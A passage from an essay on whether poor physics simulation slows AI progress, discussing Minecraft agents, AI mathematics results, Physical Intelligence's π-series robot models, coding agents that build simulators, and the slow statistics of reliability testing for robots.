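The defender of Minecraft proposed teaching a simulated child through conversation with adults. This might take ten years of experience, or 58,400 hours at 16 waking hours a day. Split among a thousand volunteers, that is about 58 hours each, which they could supply in a couple of weeks, so the labour is feasible. It is much less certain that an agent could learn as much as a child from ten years of experience.

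The Minecraft agents built so far don't show whether poor physical simulation slows AI progress. VPT and Dreamer 4 learned long sequences of actions in the game but remained specialists in it. SIMA 2 is far more general, but it started as a Gemini language model, so much of its knowledge came from outside games.

### Advanced mathematics without hands

In his thought experiment about animals with enlarged brains, Ngo treated doing advanced mathematics and discovering scientific laws as signs of general intelligence. AI systems now meet the mathematical part of that standard. The Decoder reported in May 2026 that an OpenAI model had disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In November, AI produced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a claim about the distribution of prime numbers that had been open since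 1859.

These systems did not learn mathematics mainly by handling simulated objects, so AI doesn't need simulated tool use to do advanced mathematics, even for geometric problems.

The leading models of 2026 are much less narrow than Deep Blue. GPT-6 Astra, for example, learned unfamiliar puzzle games about as efficiently as people do, and wrote simulations from photographs of real scenes. This weakens the objection, suggested by Ngo's comparison with Deep Blue, that a system might be able to prove theorems and do nothing else.

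Tool use may still have mattered in human evolution. AI systems learn from text written by people who use tools, so a model may get some of the benefit without repeating the process. AI might also have progressed even faster with rich physical worlds to train in. The proofs can't rule this out, because nobody has built such worlds and made the comparison, but they do make it hard to argue that the lack of such worlds has seriously held back reasoning.

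Mathematics and software also have an advantage over physical work, where a simulated object such as a nail only approximates the real one. A program that checks formal proofs applies the same rules in training as it does afterwards, so there is no sim-to-real gap. Code is similar, since a test can run the program itself instead of a model of it.

### The demand for software environments

Ngo's broader claim, that good training environments can be hard to build, also applies to software. To train an agent to repair large programs, a developer needs thousands of tasks, each with a copy of a large program, a bug, and tests that accept all correct repairs and no others.

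*Trust me bro just one more RL scale*, a post from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, mostly dismisses the idea that better environments of this kind will suddenly speed up AI. It predicts that progress will continue at a reasonably steady rate. That rate was already fast. Extending the trend implied that within three years AI would complete half of the self-contained, easily checked tasks that take a professional a month. Environments could still matter under this forecast, since steady improvements to them may be part of what keeps the trend going.

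The post also estimated that computing for training on one hard software task costs $10 to $1,000, assuming 100 to 1,000 attempts at $0.10 to $1 each. A reader commenting on the Redwood Research blog thought this was too low, because laboratories probably want about 100 training steps with 100 attempts in each. At the same prices, those 10,000 attempts would cost $1,000 to $10,000 per task.

Another reader asked what would happen if the tasks were physical and lasted a month, and guessed that the cost would be astronomical. RoboWorld's auditors accept simulations that run up to 200 times slower than real time. At that limit, a single attempt at a month of work, or about 160 hours, would take more than three and a half years. Developers would have to train on short pieces of the job or let the robot learn outside a detailed simulator.

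### Teaching robots without a simulator

Several of the most capable robot models learn mainly from the real world. In *teleoperation*, a person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the camera images and the person's commands. A model then learns to produce similar commands from similar images. Robots can also practise by themselves, and people can record their own hands doing tasks without a robot.

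These sources differ in cost and in how closely they match the robot. Pei ranks them in a pyramid, with teleoperation at the top because a robot can directly repeat what was recorded, though teleoperation is expensive. Gloves and other wearable devices that resemble a robot hand come next, followed by video from head-mounted cameras. Simulated data ranks below all of these, just above general images and text.

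Collections of human data have become large. Pei's survey cites datasets of 1,000 to 100,000 hours of first-person video with tracked hands, and press reports of companies holding more than 500,000 hours from wearable devices. But more data isn't always more useful. In one comparison in the survey, 10,000 hours of glove data were more useful than two million hours of web video. In another, a policy did worse with a 5:1 ratio of human to robot data than with a 2:1 ratio.

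Robot hands are also getting cheaper, which makes practice on real hardware more affordable. The Shadow Hand costs over $100,000, but by 2026 a hand with 22 independently driven joints was available for about $6,500.

Ordinary text teaches much less about physical skill. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) points out that nobody posts instructions for moving an arm to scrub a greasy pan, because readers already know how and couldn't put it into words. Moravec's paradox is the observation that tasks that are hard for people are often easy for machines, and the reverse. Physical Intelligence develops robot models, so it has an interest in this argument, but it also tested it by giving a standard model trained on images and text the same demonstrations as its own robot model. The standard model never completed a task and made 9% progress on average. Steve's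 point that language may be enough therefore seems much weaker for manual tasks than for mathematics.

### π0.5 and its successors

Physical Intelligence released π0.5 in April 2025. It can control a mobile robot that cleans kitchens and bedrooms it has never seen. TBPN Digest's *Physical Intelligence's PI05 robot can clean a home it has never seen* (2025), a summary of an interview with two people from the company, gives success rates of 50% to 80% on such tasks. Earlier methods almost never succeeded without data from the particular home.

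In November 2025 the company introduced π\*0.6, which improves through reinforcement learning on real tasks. A month later the company fine-tuned a version of π0.6 on household challenges that the roboticist Benjie Holson devised. The robot put a key in a lock, spread peanut butter with a knife, cleaned a window with a spray bottle and washed a greasy pan. Most tasks needed under nine hours of new data. The average success rate was 52%, and the company said it had not done everything possible to raise it.

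The robot did all this without force sensors. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, Holson says he had expected the tasks with keys and peanut butter to require them. Cameras on the robot's wrists recorded the knife bending and the bread squashing, and the model apparently infers the force from those images. Touch may therefore be less necessary for tool use than it seems, at least when demonstrations are plentiful. But this also makes simulation harder, because a policy that infers force from images needs simulated bread that squashes by the right amount and looks right as it does.

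Ai, Amin and colleagues introduced the next model in April. Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a network of about five billion parameters that receives camera images, the robot's joint positions and a prompt. It predicts the next 50 movement commands, which cover one second on most of the robots. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model predicts again from new images. Training maximises

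average over recordings of log π(a | o, C)

where a is the recorded run of actions, o is what the robot observed, and C is the prompt. In other words, the recorded actions should become as likely as possible given the observations and the prompt. Nothing in the formula requires a model of friction or a reward.

Besides an instruction, the prompt can give the length of the attempt, a quality score from 1 to 5, and whether the robot was making a mistake. These labels let the model learn from clumsy and failed attempts without copying them, because the user can then ask for quality 5 and no mistakes. The researchers tested this on laundry by training on the best 30%, 50% or 80% of the recordings, or on all of them. The model kept improving as they added worse recordings with labels, but the extra data could make it worse if the labels were left out.

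The prompt can also include pictures of what the scene should look like a few seconds later. A second network, trained partly on web images and human video, generates these pictures. This learned video model helps the robot without simulating every contact correctly, because the robot uses the pictures only as a goal and then reacts to what actually happens.

Ai and colleagues list robot demonstrations, the robots' own attempts, human corrections, human video and web data as training sources, but do not list a physics engine. Their model can peel vegetables, slice a zucchini and make espresso without further training for each task. It has also scooped rice into a cooker and wiped headphones with a cloth, two tasks for which the team had collected no robot data.

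π0.7 can also transfer skills to a different robot. The team had never recorded laundry folding on a pair of large industrial arms, but π0.7 folded shirts with them in 80% of attempts. Ten expert operators who were also new to folding shirts with those arms succeeded in 80.6% of attempts. The model gripped the cloth from directly above, which suited the large arms, while operators of the smaller robots had often tilted the gripper.

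A person can also coach the model through a longer task with instructions such as "open the air fryer". The researchers trained another policy on the coach's instructions, and the robot then did the task alone about as well as it had with coaching. Good coaching takes some skill. BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can* reports that an early air-fryer experiment succeeded 5% of the time, and that rewording the instructions for half an hour raised the success rate to 95%.

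π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on familiar tasks, but typically 60% to 80% of the time on new tasks or on familiar tasks with a new robot. Even these lower rates may overstate its ability to handle new tasks, because the training data is so large that the researchers can't be sure which tasks are really new. The researchers also found that removing the most varied fifth of the robot data hurt performance on new tasks much more than removing a random fifth.

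None of this amounts to the flexible tool use that the tent peg problem requires. The robots mostly used familiar tools for their usual purposes, and nobody tested whether π0.7 would pick up a stone if the hammer was missing.

### Robots at work

Reports from partner companies give a better idea of reliability than laboratory tests do. Physical Intelligence (2026) published accounts from two companies that use π0.6. One of them, Ultra, which packs online orders in warehouses, ran a robot for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If that is a share of working time, people would have controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. Remote staff step in when the model gets stuck, and their corrections become training data.

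The other company, Weave, folds laundry in San Francisco. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's recordings to the model's initial training, missed grasps fell by 42% and human interventions fell by half. Even a general model evidently still benefits a great deal from data recorded on the job.

In October, Physical Intelligence announced in *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) that outside developers could fine-tune its latest models on their own robots. The company says these models need less data than before but gives no figures, and it admits that deploying robots is challenging. Investors seem confident. *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026) reports that the company was negotiating a valuation of about $20 billion.

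Scores can be much lower on tasks that companies don't choose themselves. According to 环球网's *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026), a Chinese news report, the best model on the simulated benchmark RoboDojo-Sim had an average success rate of 36% at the start of December. It had beaten models from NVIDIA, OpenAI and other companies.

### What each kind of practice supplies cheaply

Real practice and simulation are cheap in different ways.

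| What training needs | From real robots | From simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Behaviour of grease, bread and paper towels | Correct without any equations | Needs suitable equations and measurements |
| Nine hours of experience | Nine hours on one robot | About 13 seconds at Isaac Gym's combined speed |
| A fresh start after a failure | Somebody tidies up | The program resets the scene |
| Exact positions and forces | Needs extra sensors | Available at every step |
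| Experience of dangerous mistakes | Damages things | Harmless |
| A thousand different kitchens | Travel and permission | Copies and variations, once somebody has built the first ones |

At 2,500 times real time, the speed of Isaac Gym's simulated hands, nine hours of experience would take about 13 seconds to simulate. But the robot's nine hours of real data included work with real peanut butter, and thousands of simulated hours with a rigid knife and rigid bread would not have taught it to spread peanut butter.

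A developer can therefore combine simulation with real data, using each for what it does well. Simulation suits skills that take millions of attempts to learn, such as turning a tool in the fingers. A smaller amount of real data can then correct the forces, as it did for the robots that tightened screws. Real2Worlds2Real reversed the order, starting with real demonstrations and using simulation for further practice.

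This weakens Ngo's inference for physical work as well. Poor simulation makes robots more expensive to train, since somebody has to pay for operators, hardware and time. But robots can still learn by practicing in the real world, where the physics is already correct. How much poor simulation slows them depends largely on how quickly companies can collect data. For example, 500 robots that each record eight hours a day would need 125 days to collect 500,000 hours.

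### Coding agents that build simulators

AI progress in programming may also improve the simulators. Ngo expected flexible interaction to be very difficult to implement, but part of that work is programming, which AI systems now do well. RoboWorld and Real2Worlds2Real both rely on coding agents to write the simulation.

Lorica (2026) reports in *I changed my mind about world models* that the roboticist Ken Goldberg's group gave a leading AI model access to a physics engine and a short video of a robot using a sponge to clean ink off a metal bar. The model built a simulation of the scene. Coding agents used the simulation to improve the robot's control program, which the researchers then ran on the real robot.

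The program consists of separate modules for tasks such as recognising objects, grasping and planning movements. After a failure in simulation, the agents can change the faulty module without retraining everything else. In one benchmark, a program assembled by agents performed almost as well as one by robotics experts. Lorica concludes that learned world models may not always be necessary for limited industrial tasks, since a general AI model and an ordinary physics engine can do the job together.

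In one real trial, however, the robot pushed the metal bar over. The bar's mass was unclear from the video, so the simulated mass was presumably wrong. A gentle push before wiping might have revealed the weight, but more programming skill would not have fixed the error. Coding agents can do much of the work of building simulators, but a person or robot still has to measure the real objects.

The feedback could nevertheless be strong. Better reasoning models write better simulators, which train better robots, and the robots can then collect the missing measurements. An AI system that never learned to use a tool could help build the simulated worlds in which other systems learn. Abstract reasoning would then come before flexible tool use, reversing Ngo's order.

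### Forecasts for robots

People who build robots have shortened their forecasts, but they still expect useful home robots to take years. TBPN Digest reports that in April 2025 Physical Intelligence was aiming for 98% to 99% reliability before selling to consumers and considered 15 years a realistic timeline. The company saw science as a bigger obstacle than competition.

Holson also used to think home robots were at least 15 years away. He had expected his hardest challenges to last a year or more, but Physical Intelligence completed 11 of the 15 challenges within about three months. He told Scientific American that he now thought home robots were at least six years away, mainly because even a demonstration of useful work in a human home had come much sooner than he expected.

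In *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom*, Lee (2026) regards Google's RT-2, a 2023 model that generated robot actions directly, as the robotics equivalent of GPT-3. Language models took five years to get from GPT-3 to the coding agent Claude Code. The same interval would put capable general robots in about 2028, but this is only an extrapolation. It assumes that robot data will be as easy to obtain as text was, although most text already existed when developers needed it.

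According to a summary by Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review reported in October 2026 that humanoid robots were still far from general-purpose. Researchers blamed a lack of data and poor reliability.

Holson expects these two problems to be connected. A policy that folds one sock on one table may fail with a different sock, a different table or different lighting. Each step towards working everywhere seems to take about ten times as much data. A task that needs nine hours of data in one room might then need 90 hours for several rooms and 900 for most homes. Companies can solve this part of the problem by paying for more robots. One robot working eight hours a day would need 113 days to record 900 hours, but 100 robots would need little more than a day.

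### Why real tests remain slow

Reliability is harder to achieve because failures become rarer as a robot improves, so finding them takes more attempts. If a robot succeeds in a share p of its tasks, the chance of no failures in n tasks is pⁿ. To be 95% confident that the success rate is at least p, a tester needs enough successes in a row to make pⁿ less than 0.05. The table assumes five minutes per task.

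| Success rate | Chance of 20 tasks without a failure | Successes in a row needed to confirm it | Testing time on one robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 29 | 2.4 hours |
| 99% | 82% | 299 | 25 hours |
| 99.9% | 98% | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 99.99% | 99.8% | 29,956 | 104 days |

A robot that succeeds at 90% of tasks is impressive in a laboratory, but it would usually fail at least once in a day of 20 tasks. Each additional nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, multiplies the testing time by ten. A fleet of robots can share the testing, but any change to the policy may require the tests to start again. Simulation can rule out bad policies early, but it can't confirm a success rate of 99.99% unless the simulator's errors are rarer than the robot's failures.

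Lorica describes a case at Ambi Robotics, which makes warehouse robots. The company's coding agents analysed 500 events from working robots and wrote three possible improvements in about ten hours. Ambi then tested all three in customers' warehouses for ten days. Two made the robots slower. The third let them handle 4.2 more packages an hour, and Ambi installed it on 30% of its US fleet.

The tests took 24 times as long as the programming, so even instant programming would have shortened the whole cycle by only 4%, from 250 hours to 240. If we assume that engineers would have needed 20 days to write the same improvements, the agents cut the cycle from 30 days to a little over ten. Coding agents can therefore speed up robotics considerably at first, but further gains require faster tests, or simulators good enough to have rejected the two bad changes before testing.

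The history of self-driving cars suggests that this could take a long time. Holson notes that Waymo was driving on public roads in 2009, but that he couldn't buy a ride until 2024.
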